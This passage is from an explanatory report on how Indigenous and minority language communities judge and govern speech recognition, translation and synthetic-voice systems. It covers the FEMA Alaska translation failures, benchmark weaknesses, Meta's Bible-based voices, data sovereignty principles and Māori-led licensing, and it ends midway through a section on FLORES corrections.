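# Community Validation of Language Technology for Indigenous and Minority Languages

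## What validation means for a language with few speakers or little data

In community validation, a language community chooses who judges whether a language system is good enough, and by what criteria. These systems transcribe speech, translate text or answer questions. Their developers usually test them in some way before release, but often without asking speakers what a good result would be, and sometimes without showing any speaker the output. This does limited damage in English, because millions of people read the output and complain about mistakes. A language with ten thousand speakers, or forty, has too few readers to catch mistakes this way.

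In September 2022 the remnants of Typhoon Merbok flooded Alaska's west coast. The US disaster agency, FEMA, hired a California company, Accent on Languages, to translate instructions on applying for aid into two Alaska Native languages, Yugtun (Central Yup'ik) and Iñupiaq. About 10,000 people in the Yukon-Kuskokwim Delta, at least half its population, learn Yugtun before English, and about 3,000 people farther north speak Iñupiaq. According to *Lost in translation* (2023), by the public radio station KYUK, speakers of Yugtun and neighbouring languages could not understand the translations. The supposed Yugtun for the name of a news desk meant "when she said so, the dog ran farther off from the curtain." A brochure meant to be in Iñupiaq, which uses mostly Latin letters, was written in the syllabic script of Inuktitut, a Canadian language, and Inuktitut speakers also found it garbled. A FEMA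 spokesperson thought the pages looked odd when they arrived, but the agency still sent translations to at least two radio stations and two newspapers.

Nobody has shown that a machine produced these translations, and it seems doubtful. Gary Holton, a linguist who spent 20 years documenting Alaska Native languages, traced the Yugtun passages to folklore and interviews that a researcher recorded in the Russian Far East in the 1940s. Someone had taken the words and "just put them in some random order", he told Thiessen (2023) in *‘Your husband is a polar bear, skinny’*. The company's chief executive blamed the translators and dropped them, according to MultiLingual's *Gibberish translations marred disaster relief effort in Alaska*, but did not answer Thiessen's question about how the errors arose. This looks like a person copying text rather than a translation program failing. *Artificial Intelligence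 (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*, by Aidan Pine with the First Peoples' Cultural Council of British Columbia and the nonprofit Endangered Languages Project, still lists the case among the harms of AI as "believed to be AI-translated", citing a KYUK report that does not mention machine translation.

Either way, nobody who could read the languages had checked the translations. High Country News' *How Alaska Natives are underserved by emergency translation services* reported that agency staff rarely double-check finished translations and that no formal certification system exists for the translators. Accent refunded the $3,385.13 it had billed for the two languages, and FEMA told Thiessen that nobody lost aid because of the errors. When another typhoon hit the region in 2025, a FEMA spokesperson told High Country News (*Can AI translate Native languages in times of disaster*) that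 the agency now hires only Alaska-based vendors for these languages and requires a second quality review.

The suspicion of AI is stronger for *The Most Frequently Used Plains Cree Adjectives*, a vocabulary book credited to "Thomas Bear", whom nobody in the small circle of Cree teachers seemed to know. The Cree instructor Kevin Lewis skimmed a sample for APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book* and sensed within seconds that something was wrong. The book glossed *nikan*, "in the front", as "all", and Lewis did not recognise some other entries. Its premise was also wrong, since Cree does not really have adjectives. Three AI detectors rated the introduction 100 per cent machine-written, though such detectors are unreliable and nobody has identified the author. Amazon removed the book after APTN asked about it, but similar titles stayed on sale, and an Ojibwe series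 returned under new listings.

Lewis saw the problem in seconds, but persuading a retailer takes longer. In *AI*, a University of Alberta technical report, Arppe (2024) set out to make the case page by page because "we have to show systematically that they are entirely fraudulent and gibberish."

### The technologies and their training

Speech recognition turns recorded speech into text, and machine translation turns text in one language into text in another. A large language model is a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word or part of a word. With further training it becomes a chatbot, and it can also translate. All of these systems learn from examples, called training data, which may be recordings paired with transcripts, sentences paired with translations, or text alone. None of them contains a written grammar that a speaker could read and correct.

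Large language models learn small languages mostly by accident, because developers collect whatever text is on the web and some of it happens to be in Yoruba or Quechua. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) calls this "incidental multilingualism."

Developers measure how well a system works by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. A benchmark also needs data, and for many languages the only sizeable text with a translation is the Bible. In *Omnilingual MT* (2026), Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues at Meta present a translator for more than 1,600 languages. They used Bible text for training and suggested the Gospel of John as the test. They acknowledge that the subject matter is narrow and the language often old and formal. A good score on John therefore doesn't show that the system can translate what people say at a clinic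 appointment.

### Low-resource, endangered, Indigenous, minority

People use "low-resource," "endangered," "Indigenous" and "minority" almost interchangeably, but the words describe different things. "Low-resource" refers to how much data a language has. Alastruey and colleagues call a language low-resource if it has fewer than one million sentences paired with a translation, extremely low-resource below 40,000 (roughly a Bible plus one other source), and zero-resource below 1,000. "Endangered" refers to whether people will go on speaking the language, "Indigenous" to whose language it is, and "minority" to its position within a particular country.

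Latin has few living speakers but enough text for Google Translate to handle it (Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson, 2024, *It's how you do things that matters*). It is neither low-resource nor Indigenous in the usual sense. Yugtun is Indigenous and a minority language in the United States, but about half the population of its own delta grows up with it. Whether it is endangered depends on the village. By Thiessen's figures, children learn it as their first language in 17 of the 68 villages where people speak it. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers and is in no danger of disappearing, but developers still class it as low-resource.

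Each label points to a different obstacle to validation. Where data is scarce, outsiders have little to test the technology against. Where speakers are few, few people can judge it, and they are probably busy teaching. "Indigenous" raises a people's claim to govern its own language, which more data cannot settle. Technology for a minority language often has a buyer, such as FEMA, that cannot read the language. Cooper and colleagues prefer the term "under-served", which attributes the deficiency to the technology industry rather than the language.

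The data thresholds are also at best a rough guide to quality. Alastruey and colleagues found that their system translated some languages well with under 1,000 sentence pairs, probably because a closely related language had plenty.

### What word error rate counts

The standard score for speech recognition is the word error rate. A program lines up the recogniser's output with a correct transcript and counts the words that the recogniser replaced, dropped or added:

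Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words actually spoken

Suppose a speaker says ten words: "The Māori nurse said do not take the tablets tonight."

| Recogniser's output | Errors | Word error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Māori nurse said do take the tablet late tonight | "not" dropped, "tablets" replaced, "late" added | 3/10 = 30% |
| The Maori nurse said do not take the tablets tonight | "Māori" replaced by "Maori" | 1/10 = 10% |
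| The Māori nurse said do take the tablets tonight | "not" dropped | 1/10 = 10% |

Any reader would understand the second output despite its missing vowel mark, yet it gets the same score as the third, which tells a patient to do what the nurse forbade. Some scoring programs strip vowel marks before comparing texts, which gives the second output a perfect score. This doesn't solve the problem, because the marks can carry meaning. In Māori, *wahine* means "woman" and *wāhine* means "women".

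Word error rates are also hard to compare between languages. Lewis describes Cree as built from "word sentences", long words that each express what English would say in a whole clause. One wrong sound in a ten-word English sentence gives an error rate of 10%, while in a one-word Cree sentence it gives 100%. Insertions can push the rate above 100%, since the formula divides by the number of words spoken, not the number printed. Engineers often report an error rate per character as well, which reduces this problem but is no better at showing how much a lost "not" changes the meaning.

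Mukherjee and colleagues scored translations with chrF++, which measures how many short runs of letters and words an output shares with a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Across 203 languages, the best of five chatbots averaged 45 when translating into English and 35 when translating out of it. A score of 35 gives a speaker very little help in deciding whether to trust the chatbot's translations.

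### Match, use and acceptance

Scores like these measure only whether the output matches a reference. That is worth measuring, though the reference can itself be wrong, as it is in places in FLEURS, a widely used speech test set. Only people can judge whether the output is useful for something speakers want to do and whether it is acceptable to the community.

How accurate a speech recogniser needs to be can depend on its use. Cooper and colleagues interviewed 17 researchers who work in or with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities, and several wanted tools for searching archives of old recordings. A recogniser that gets a third of the words wrong might be good enough for that if it catches enough names and places to lead a listener to the right tape, but it would be dangerous in a clinic.

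Comparing output with a reference measures acceptability even less well. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that opens its reply in Korean with the equivalent of "Good question!" The grammar is fine, but the remark follows English conversational habit and can sound awkward in a language that marks social rank in its verb endings. Oh, Cha and colleagues also argue that a metric that allows only one correct answer will give a lower score to a reply that suits the culture but differs from the reference. Pine and the two organisations report a concern unrelated to wording: some tools imitate the voices of Indigenous community members without consent, especially those of people who have died, and a better imitation would score higher while causing more offence.

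In *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language* (Dalton-Reedy, 2026), Catherine Greenwood, who chairs New Zealand's sign language board, asks two of these questions about AI tools that teach signing: "Have Deaf people themselves been involved? Are they using the right signs?" The questions need separate answers because a developer could get every sign right without involving Deaf people.

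Researchers often use benchmark performance as a proxy for how usable a model is in real tasks. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) does this, and calls languages with higher scores more ready for AI applications. There may be no easier way to compare many languages at once, but a high score is weak evidence that speakers of a given language can use the model. Cooper and colleagues warn against substituting benchmark performance for usability.

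### How many languages systems claim to cover

Technology companies now claim to support very large numbers of languages. Google Translate's product head, Yao (2026), wrote in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* that it works for almost 250 languages, including endangered and Indigenous ones. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) offers speech recognition for more than 1,600 languages, and Meta claims the same number for its translation counterpart.

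The number of languages covered shrinks as the standard rises. Alastruey and colleagues report that their translator performs above a trivial level from 1,600 languages but into only about 1,200, and that current models "understand sufficiently well" a little over 400. They also warn that at this scale many systems produce text that looks fluent but is unintelligible or not in the target language. Commercial products cover even fewer languages. Meta trained Muse Voice Transcribe, the transcription product it launched in September 2026, on more than 70 languages, according to Stasimioti (2026), in *Meta Latest Lab With Real-Time Multilingual Transcription*.

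It is hard to establish which languages a chatbot is claimed to support. Mukherjee and colleagues found that no major provider publishes an official list, so they asked five models (since replaced by newer versions) to list their supported languages, wording the request in 20 ways. Combined across all wordings, the lists ranged from 18 languages for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 187 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 4 Maverick named between 1 and 183 languages, depending on the wording. The researchers then had each model write a sentence in every language it had named and ran the sentences through a language identifier, a program that guesses which language a text is in. After this check, Llama's combined list fell to 134 languages, and only English remained on its list for all 20 wordings.

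Even 134 is a generous count, because a language identifier checks whether a text looks like the language but not whether it makes sense. It might well have accepted the FEMA documents. Julia Jimmie, the KYUK translator who read them, told High Country News that they "were Yup'ik words all right", but jumbled.

### Why learners are worse off than fluent speakers

The Merbok translations insulted people but fooled hardly anyone who could read the language, and many residents could fall back on English. A learner has neither protection. Someone who picks up a wrong Spanish word will probably hear the right one within days, from a teacher, a film or a stranger. *Anishinaabemowin*, the group of languages that includes Ojibwe, has fewer than 10,000 speakers in the United States and around 25,000 in Canada, according to NPR's *Meet the robots programmed by kids to speak their Indigenous languages*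 (2026), and some Native American languages have a few dozen fluent speakers or none. A learner of one of these languages can go on using a wrong word for years and may teach it to a child.

Current systems make this worse by answering anyway. Mukherjee and colleagues told their five chatbots that they could decline a task, but on most tasks the models still answered more than 94% of the time and were correct far less often. Learners are also a large part of the audience. Yao writes that about a third of people who use Google Translate on a phone use it to learn or practise a language, though the figure covers all languages and most of those people are presumably not studying Cree. Errors can also return as training data, for instance through machine-translated articles in small Wikipedia editions.

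Pine and the two organisations conclude that false information can do disproportionate harm to revitalisation, particularly where few fluent speakers remain. This is the judgement of people who do revitalisation work, and they provide no measurement of the harm or count of learners misled. Still, it is easy to believe that the harm could happen in the way described in a warning about the Ojibwe book in the same series, reprinted in Anishinabek News' *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*. The person likely to be harmed is a new learner who tries out what the book taught and ends up "hurt and discouraged".

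Pine and the organisations therefore want companies to say whether qualified speakers review a model before its release. They also ask how a company knows that those speakers have the authority to verify anything on their community's behalf.

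## Who has the authority to judge a system

A fluent speaker can tell whether a sentence is right, but fluency doesn't entitle anyone to approve a system on behalf of everyone else who speaks the language. If a company pays three speakers to rate its output, it gets the opinions of those three people. Whether their ratings have any wider authority depends on who picked the speakers, who wrote the rating form, and who decides what happens after a bad score.

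### Five powers

Judging a language system requires at least five decisions, and different people can have authority over each. Suppose a health service is considering a speech recogniser for its clinics.

| Power | What its holder decides |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing the task | Whether the clinics should have a recogniser at all, or something else, such as more interpreters |
| Setting the criteria | Which mistakes matter, whose dialect counts, and how many errors are too many |
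| Giving the verdict | Whether the recogniser meets those criteria |
| Deciding on release | Who may use it, and on what terms |
| Withdrawing the system | Whether to stop its use when trouble appears |

The verdict is the easiest of these powers for a developer to give away. Speakers fill in a rating form, and the developer keeps control of the budget, the schedule and the launch. Many projects that call themselves "community-based" go no further. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) points out that the label can cover anything from occasional consultation to full self-government. The verdict alone gives validators (community members who judge output for others to rely on) little power. They may think the tool should not exist, but the form gives them no way to say so. If they rate the tool as poor, the developer can still launch it.

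A synthetic Māori voice shows that a good evaluation does not necessarily lead to release. At the University of Waikato in New Zealand, Te Taka Keegan and a master's student, Kingsley Eng, trained a text-to-speech program on less than eight hours of recordings of Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher who speaks the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, reports that the tests went well. A professional evaluator of Māori assessed the voice throughout its development. When 68 fluent speakers, some of them Katipa's relatives, tried to tell the real voice from the synthetic one, they were right 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

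*University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led 'sovereign AI'* (Te Ao Māori News, February 2026) described the voice as nearing public release. By May, Keegan was instead discussing its guardianship with Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, the three iwi (tribes) to which Katipa belongs. Keegan had already told 1News, in *What is real?* (2025), that from a Māori perspective the right question was who should be the voice's guardian, not who owned it. The evaluator and the 68 listeners could establish that the voice was good, but they could not decide on behalf of the three iwi that it should be released to the public.

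### A scale of involvement

Olewale and colleagues propose a scale for comparing projects. It has four dimensions: initiative (who started the project), design authority (who shapes its goals and methods), operational leadership (who runs it from day to day) and data governance (who owns and controls the data). Outsiders can hold each of these, or the community can, or they can share it. The combinations give five levels:

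1. Outsiders consult the community, perhaps before the launch, and run everything themselves.
2. Community members contribute data or feedback, while outsiders plan and control the work.
3. Community members run the daily work of a project that outsiders designed.
4. Outsiders start the project, but the community's priorities substantially reshape it.
5. The community starts the project, makes the decisions, does the work and governs the data.

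Olewale and colleagues apply the scale to seven projects that gathered text or recordings. Five of them show the range:

| Language | Initiative | Design | Operations | Data governance | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khinalug (Azerbaijan) | outside | outside | outside | outside | 2 |
| Meher/Woirata (Indonesia) | outside | outside | community | shared | 3 |
| Tsuut'ina (Canada) | outside | shared | shared | shared | 4 |
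| Nafsan (Vanuatu) | shared | shared | community | shared | 4 |
| Hula (Papua New Guinea) | community | community | community | community | 5 |

The Khinalug and Hula projects both collected language data with speakers' help, so both could be called community-based. In the Khinalug project, outsiders held all four kinds of control. The Hula project began in a WhatsApp group whose members were discussing a long-running Bible translation and wondered whether AI could speed it up. One member, who had a technical background but was not a web developer, used AI coding tools to build a translation platform called Vavanagi. The group's administrators became its reviewers, and members living in towns provided prize money for translators in the village.

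The people who placed Vavanagi at the top of the scale also invented the scale and run or study the platform, though the facts they report support the placement. A bigger limitation for validation is that the scale was made for data collection. Design authority covers the choice of task, and probably the criteria. Data governance covers the recordings, but not necessarily a model trained on them. None of the four dimensions covers who may release or withdraw a finished system, so a project could reach level 4 without settling that. Even the Hula community has not yet had to decide this, because Vavanagi has so far produced only sentences, and the translation program and speech recogniser are still plans.

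### What OCAP, CARE and consent require

Two sets of principles go further than the scale on what happens to data after collection. Both come from the movement for Indigenous data sovereignty, Indigenous peoples' claim to govern how data about them and their languages is collected, owned and used.

The First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada maintains the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession). Under them, a First Nation collectively owns information about itself, much as a person owns their personal information. The First Nation controls how others collect and use that information, can see it wherever it is kept, and should preferably have physical possession of it.

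People usually apply OCAP to training data, but test recordings and validators' ratings are also information about a community. A developer who follows OCAP would therefore have to show the community the system's individual failures as well as its average score, and could not keep the test set for the next product. OCAP's possession principle is the most awkward for developers, because if the test recordings stay on the community's own computer, the developer has to run the model there. However, this also prevents anyone from training a model on the test recordings, as long as they never leave that computer.

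CARE, developed by the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Its terms are broader than OCAP's. Collective benefit means that the community is better off with the system than without it, which accuracy scores don't measure. Authority to control covers releasing and withdrawing the system as well as judging it. Responsibility means that developers answer to the community for how they used its data, and ethics means weighing harms as the community sees them.

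Free, prior and informed consent is an older idea, familiar from disputes over mines and dams, and it appears in the 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. It means that people can refuse without pressure, and that developers must ask before work begins and explain what they intend and what could go wrong. Pine, the First Peoples' Cultural Council and the Endangered Languages Project added the word "continued" in their June 2026 statement. They want companies to ask again before deploying or distributing a model, its training data or any synthetic speech.

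The community must be asked again before release because no one can know before training how well the system will work in its language. Companies may demonstrate it in English, but the statement says that almost no known AI technology can reach English-level quality in any Indigenous language. Consent to building a system therefore can't be informed consent to releasing it. The community needs the test results first, which makes validation part of consent as well as quality control.

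### The questions in the June 2026 statement

The organisations behind the statement are themselves intermediaries. British Columbia's government set up the First Peoples' Cultural Council in 1990 to help First Nations in the province revitalise their languages and arts. The Endangered Languages Project is a US nonprofit. Pine works at Canada's National Research Council, and the contributors include Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku Media, a Māori media organisation in New Zealand's far north.

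The sixth of ten questions for communities to put to technology companies is about who judges a system. It covers whether qualified speakers review the system before release and whether those speakers have a mandate from their community. A company could have a good review process but no mandate, for instance if it hired fluent speakers through an agency that never contacted the community's leadership.

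The seventh question is who decides whether the likely benefits of release outweigh the risks, and what happens to the views of the people invited to help decide. The eighth is what prevents the release of a model that performs poorly, and what process a company has for responding to a community's concerns or objections. Such a process falls short of a right of withdrawal, because a company could reply to every objection without acting on any of them.

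The statement's recommendations to companies are stricter than its questions. It recommends that community collaborators own the data and models entirely and decide on the use of synthetic speech. It also recommends that no company release the data or models as open source without clear consent from a community language authority, meaning a person or body that the community recognises as entitled to decide on the use of its language. The recommendations don't explain how an outsider should identify that authority, and they have no legal force. A community can refuse to cooperate until it gets good answers to the questions, but this doesn't work on a company that no longer needs its cooperation because it has already taken recordings from the web.

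### Meta's Bible voices

The statement's main example is Massively Multilingual Speech, a set of models that Meta released in 2023. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2023) describes speech recognition and synthetic voices for 1,107 languages. The researchers built both using recordings of New Testament readings from Faith Comes By Hearing, an organisation that publishes audio Bibles, and from two Bible websites. Most recordings have a single reader. This suits text-to-speech, which learns one voice at a time, but it also means the synthetic voice imitates a particular person.

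Four of these voices speak Indigenous languages of Canada. According to Pine and the two organisations, Meta scraped the recordings in apparent violation of Faith Comes By Hearing's terms of use. They also accuse Meta of building and releasing the voices without consulting any Indigenous community or speaker, and of using people's recordings without their knowledge or permission.

Meta tested the voices in a way that needed few speakers. Pratap and colleagues asked listeners to rate naturalness and sound quality from 1 to 5. Except for English, listeners did not have to know the language, because people who could judge so many languages were hard to find. These ratings covered a sample of at most 61 languages from FLEURS, which includes no Indigenous language of Canada. For the full 1,107, the team relied on automatic measures. A speech recogniser transcribed the synthetic speech, and a program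 compared the transcript with the text the voice was supposed to read. On this test, 85% of the voices met the team's standard of no more than one wrong character in twenty. The recogniser was trained on the same collection of New Testament readings as the voices.

The test still has some value despite that circularity, because an unclear voice would have failed it. But it could easily miss a fault shared by the voice and the recogniser. A speaker would have heard such a fault at once, and Meta had recordings of at least one speaker of every language.

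Pratap and colleagues asked native speakers of a few languages, including Mongolian and Persian, to check whether the speech recognisers produced too many religious words. They also consulted Christian ethicists, who advised that most Christians would not consider the New Testament too sacred for machine learning. That advice settles an ethical question about the text, but it leaves open whether the people who read it aloud agreed to the use of their voices, or whether their communities agreed to have the models.

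Willison noted in *Introducing speech-to-text, text-to-speech, and more for 1,100+ languages* that the models' licence forbids commercial use. This kept other companies from selling the voices, but anyone could still download one and make it say anything. If the statement's account is right, the Canadian communities held none of the five powers, including the power to give a verdict.

### Meta's defence and later practice

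Meta justified the project by saying that most of these languages had no speech technology. It warned in its announcement that nearly half of the world's languages could disappear within a lifetime, and mentioned Tatuyo, which has only a few hundred speakers. Meta's researchers developed the argument two years later in *Omnilingual ASR*, where they argue that "not building ASR [automatic speech recognition] for long-tail languages is itself a decision." They write that fear of doing harm has kept some researchers away from small languages altogether, while oral archives remain unsearchable and younger speakers may turn to languages that have better tools.

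This is a good argument for building speech recognition. It is a weaker argument for building synthetic voices modelled on Bible readers, since they don't make an archive easier to search. It also doesn't show that a company may build a system before consulting the community. Meta's researchers seem to agree, because they respond to the ethical concerns by calling for closer collaboration with communities.

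Meta did change its practice, launching a partner programme with UNESCO in February 2025. According to *Meta Adds Indigenous Languages to Speech and Translation AI* (Parisi, 2025), the company sought partners who could supply more than ten hours of transcribed speech and at least 200 translated sentences. For *Omnilingual ASR*, local organisations recruited and paid native speakers. The plan was to record ten speakers of each language for an hour each, in some 350 to 400 languages. Participants chose from more than 1,500 questions and could stray from the subject. One began by imagining life as a bird and ended by describing in detail how local species nest.

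Meta also had proficient speakers of 206 languages check whether small samples of data, collected by a different contractor, were acceptable examples of the labeled language. They found wrong labels in 20 languages. Where communities disputed the standard classification of their language, as some speakers of Ladin in the Italian Alps did, Meta adopted names that those communities supported.

These are real improvements, because speakers received money, had some choice of subject and judged a sample of the data. But they had no choice about how the models would be released. Meta said from the start of the partner programme that the models would be open source, so a community that wanted a recogniser with restricted access could only decline to take part.

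*Omnilingual ASR* also lets people add a language that Meta left out by giving the model a few transcribed recordings. The results are worse than with full training, but a community no longer has to wait for Meta to choose its language. Anyone else with a few recordings can add a language too, including a collector who has old tapes and no permission to use them. Meta's researchers acknowledge that their models could be used for surveillance or unwanted moderation, and they call for "participatory governance" in response. Such governance would have little control over copies that people have already downloaded.

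### Oversight and refusal

The New Zealand Sign Language Board, which promotes and maintains the language, made a demand similar to the one in Canada. In a statement of October 2026, reported by Dalton-Reedy, the Board declared that "public visibility does not mean people have consented" to the use of their language, image or movement in AI. The statement covers research and testing as well as training. A researcher who assembles a test set from public videos of people signing would therefore need their consent, even if the purpose were to show that a product works badly.

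The Board accepts that AI could improve access to information and services. It wants Deaf people and Turi Māori (Māori who are Deaf) involved in development, and human expertise to remain central in healthcare and justice. In slides from 2026, the adult education body ACE Aotearoa calls for Deaf people to design tools "from start to finish" and then lead the monitoring.

Many Deaf people earn their living by teaching sign language, and Catherine Greenwood, the Board's chair, asks what happens to their income if an avatar starts to teach it. Her concern shows why it matters who sets the criteria. An accuracy test would not reveal this problem, and a more accurate avatar would probably make it worse.

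In Mexico, the debate begins with whether a community wants its language in an AI system at all. AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) contrasts the views of Indigenous activists with a session on AI and living heritage where UNESCO asked how communities had taken part in existing applications. Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, an Ayuujk linguist, wants communities to first consider whether they need AI, given the water, energy and minerals it consumes. In the terms used here, she insists that the community should choose the task and be free to choose none.

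Aguilar Gil opposes turning languages into vehicles for a particular economic system, not technology itself. In a column for *El País*, she wrote that if digital tools were collective goods with fair access, nobody would dispute including Indigenous languages, because every language has an equal right to be used in every sphere. Marco Martínez, an Ayuujk activist, similarly sees no point in a language being in a system whose code the community doesn't own.

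Aguilar Gil also complains that states encourage storytelling apps in Indigenous languages but not systems for hospitals, courts or public offices. A community can therefore lose the choice of task when an outsider builds something it did not ask for, or when no one builds what it needs. Validating the finished storytelling app would not reveal either problem.

Some people have started to practise this kind of deliberation. In May 2026 Rising Voices, a programme that supports digital activists, brought together fifteen speakers of Tsotsil, Tseltal and Ch'ol in San Cristóbal de las Casas to discuss whether and how they wanted to engage with AI. Those languages have well over a million speakers between them, so fifteen activists can hardly refuse AI on behalf of everyone else.

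### Does anyone speak for a whole community?

Hardly any body has the authority to judge a system, and this is the most common objection to giving communities authority over release. The bodies that exist tend to have partial or borrowed mandates. The Hula reviewers, for example, have their role because they run a WhatsApp group. The New Zealand Sign Language Board has Deaf members, but the minister for disability issues announced its three newest ones, in the New Zealand Government's *Three new appointments to the NZSL Board* (2026). One of the three, Rāhera Turner, also chairs the Board's Māori-led advisory group, according to Whaikaha's *NZSL Board and Te Rōpū Kaitiaki welcome new members*. About 25,000 people use the language, not all of them Deaf, and they may well disagree about who should have the final say.

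Companies can work with official language bodies when they choose to. Peter-Lucas Jones, the chief executive of Te Hiku Media, told Scoop (2024) that the pronunciation in OpenAI's and Google's tools made it clear that no proficient Māori speakers had been involved. Two years later, Google worked with the Māori Language Commission to improve how Google Maps pronounces Māori place names (Tukaki, 2026). The commission is a reasonable body to consult about the public use of the language, though it does not speak for every Māori person on every subject.

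Keegan went to three iwi about Katipa's voice because it belongs to a dialect and a line of ancestors. He also hopes that iwi will eventually have their own language models, such as one for Maniapoto and another for Tūhoe, rather than a single model for all of Māori. Working with each iwi separately makes it easier to find someone with a mandate, but it also divides an already small supply of recordings, which will probably make the models worse.

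Different people can hold these powers. Any competent speaker can report that a sentence is wrong, and a panel can have a procedure for handling disagreements between speakers. Approving a release requires a stronger mandate, because it affects people who took no part in the rating. A developer that can't find a perfect representative of a community still lacks the authority to decide alone, and has reason to consult several imperfect representatives and record what each had the authority to decide.

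A council or board could still block a tool that many speakers want, perhaps to protect its own position. It is also hard to see who could refuse a speech recogniser on behalf of everyone who speaks a language as large as Hausa. The case for a collective veto is most convincing where the community is small, the data comes from identifiable people, and a recognised body already makes decisions about the language.

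### Open or closed release

The other serious objection is that closed data and models slow down research and help fewer people. Meta's researchers have evidence that openness helps. They report that health workers in Nigeria use *Omnilingual ASR* to transcribe Hausa in community clinics, although the researchers have no results yet on patient care. They also adapted the open models separately to each of eleven languages, using between five and ten hours of training recordings per language. The specialised models made far fewer mistakes than general models of the same size. For Central Kurdish, the smallest model's character error rate fell from 15% to 6%. Training a small model this way took about an hour on 32 processors. A community with a few hours of recordings could rent that much computing power, but it could not have produced the original model.

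Projects that restrict access to their own models also depend on open-source tools. The Waikato voice runs on Piper, an open-source speech program, and uses pronunciation rules from another open tool. Te Hiku Media trains its models with an open-source toolkit from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022), a set of slides by Mahelona, advises other small-language groups to embrace open software and hardware but not to store their data on "free" platforms such as YouTube or Facebook.

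The dispute over openness is about sharing recordings and models that can reproduce a language or a person's voice. Few people on either side object to sharing code. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) profiles Amber Craig, a Māori technologist who argues that the value of data leaves the community when people keep handing it to companies that don't care about them. Openness gives everyone the same permission to use the material, but the organisations with the most computing power can do the most with it.

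Te Hiku Media applied the Kaitiakitanga licence both to the recordings it collected and to the speech recogniser it trained on them. *Kaitiakitanga* is Māori for guardianship, and the idea resembles Craig's description of data as a living treasure that people look after without owning it. A normal open licence grants permission in advance to anyone who follows its terms, whatever their purpose, but the Kaitiakitanga licence allows people to use the data only for the benefit of Māori.

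Te Hiku collected a lot of data despite the restriction. In a ten-day campaign, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of labelled speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. Meta aimed for ten hours per language in its paid collection. Te Hiku's resulting recogniser reached 92% accuracy in Māori and 82% in speech that mixes Māori and English. The promise of guardianship may have encouraged people to take part, but Te Hiku was also a broadcaster they already knew, so it is hard to tell how much the licence contributed.

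The licence has three weaknesses. First, somebody has to decide what counts as a benefit to Māori, which again raises the question of who has the authority to judge. Second, researchers have to make a case for access, which they wouldn't need to do for an open dataset, and some will work on another language instead. Third, the licence restrains only people who respect it or fear a lawsuit. ChatGPT and Claude already write fluent Māori, and Telkom University's repost attributes this to text and audio that companies scraped without permission.

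Te Hiku's approach is also hard to copy. Mahelona's slides list $15 million in funding among Te Hiku's achievements. The Hula community spent less than $20 on technology for Vavanagi, but it has not yet trained a model. Most of the 1,600 languages in *Omnilingual ASR* probably have no organisation like Te Hiku that would have built a recogniser if Meta hadn't. Without an open model, those languages may have no recogniser for years. Pine and the two organisations would still let each community decide whether to accept an open model, and some presumably would.

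A developer who is unsure can at least start with restricted access, because a closed model can be opened later, but nobody can recall the copies of an open one. Delay also keeps the technology from people who could use it. A clinic that transcribes Hausa has to work without a recogniser in the meantime, and the public has to wait for Katipa's voice while three iwi decide.

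## Building tests from the community's own speech and questions

The people who build a benchmark set many of the criteria for judging a system. They choose whose voices it includes, what topics it covers and which spellings count as correct, and developers who want a high score will work on those things first. Outsiders have made these choices for most small languages.

In New Zealand, Te Hiku Media built a Māori speech test called Te Taumata from its own radio archive. In India, three organisations ran Samiksha, in which speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam wrote health questions for chatbots and rated the answers. Both projects arose from dissatisfaction with existing benchmarks, and Te Hiku published the more detailed criticism.

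### The trouble with FLEURS

FLEURS is the usual public speech test for Māori, but its sentences were translated from English. They come from an earlier benchmark, FLORES-101, which contains 3,001 sentences from English Wikipedia that professional translators put into 101 languages. FLEURS consists of recordings of people reading 2,009 of those sentences aloud. Because the sentences are the same in every language, a developer can test translation from Hausa into Northern Sotho without going through English. But using the same sentences also limits every community's test to topics taken from English Wikipedia.

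In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, a 2024 conference paper, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues at Te Hiku assessed the Māori sentences as they would a student's writing and found them weak. For heavy traffic, the translator had used *taumaha*, which describes something physically or emotionally heavy, although Māori has other words for congestion. Some sentences followed English grammar, and others had the wrong particles or misplaced macrons (the marks for long vowels). These are typical mistakes of beginner and intermediate learners. Māori people came up only four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago, and nothing in the text dealt with Māori life today.

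The recordings also had problems: Duncan and colleagues could make out only four speakers, two of them with poor pronunciation, and some readers misread their lines. In a sentence about a teacher and pupils, one reader turned *hiahia* ("want") into *haehae* ("slash") and changed four more of the first fifteen words. Because the printed sentence counts as the correct transcript, a recogniser that transcribed this reader exactly would be marked wrong on five of those fifteen words, an error rate of 33%, while one that guessed the intended sentence regardless of the audio could get a perfect score. Nobody has published a count of such misreadings, so we can't easily tell how much they distort the average.

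### Corrections to FLORES in four African languages

Te Hiku makes its own speech recogniser, so it is not a neutral critic of the test its competitors use. But a team with no stake in Māori found similar faults in FLORES. For *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues, 2024), native speakers compared the translations with the English and corrected them. FLORES has two public parts, one for development and one for final tests.

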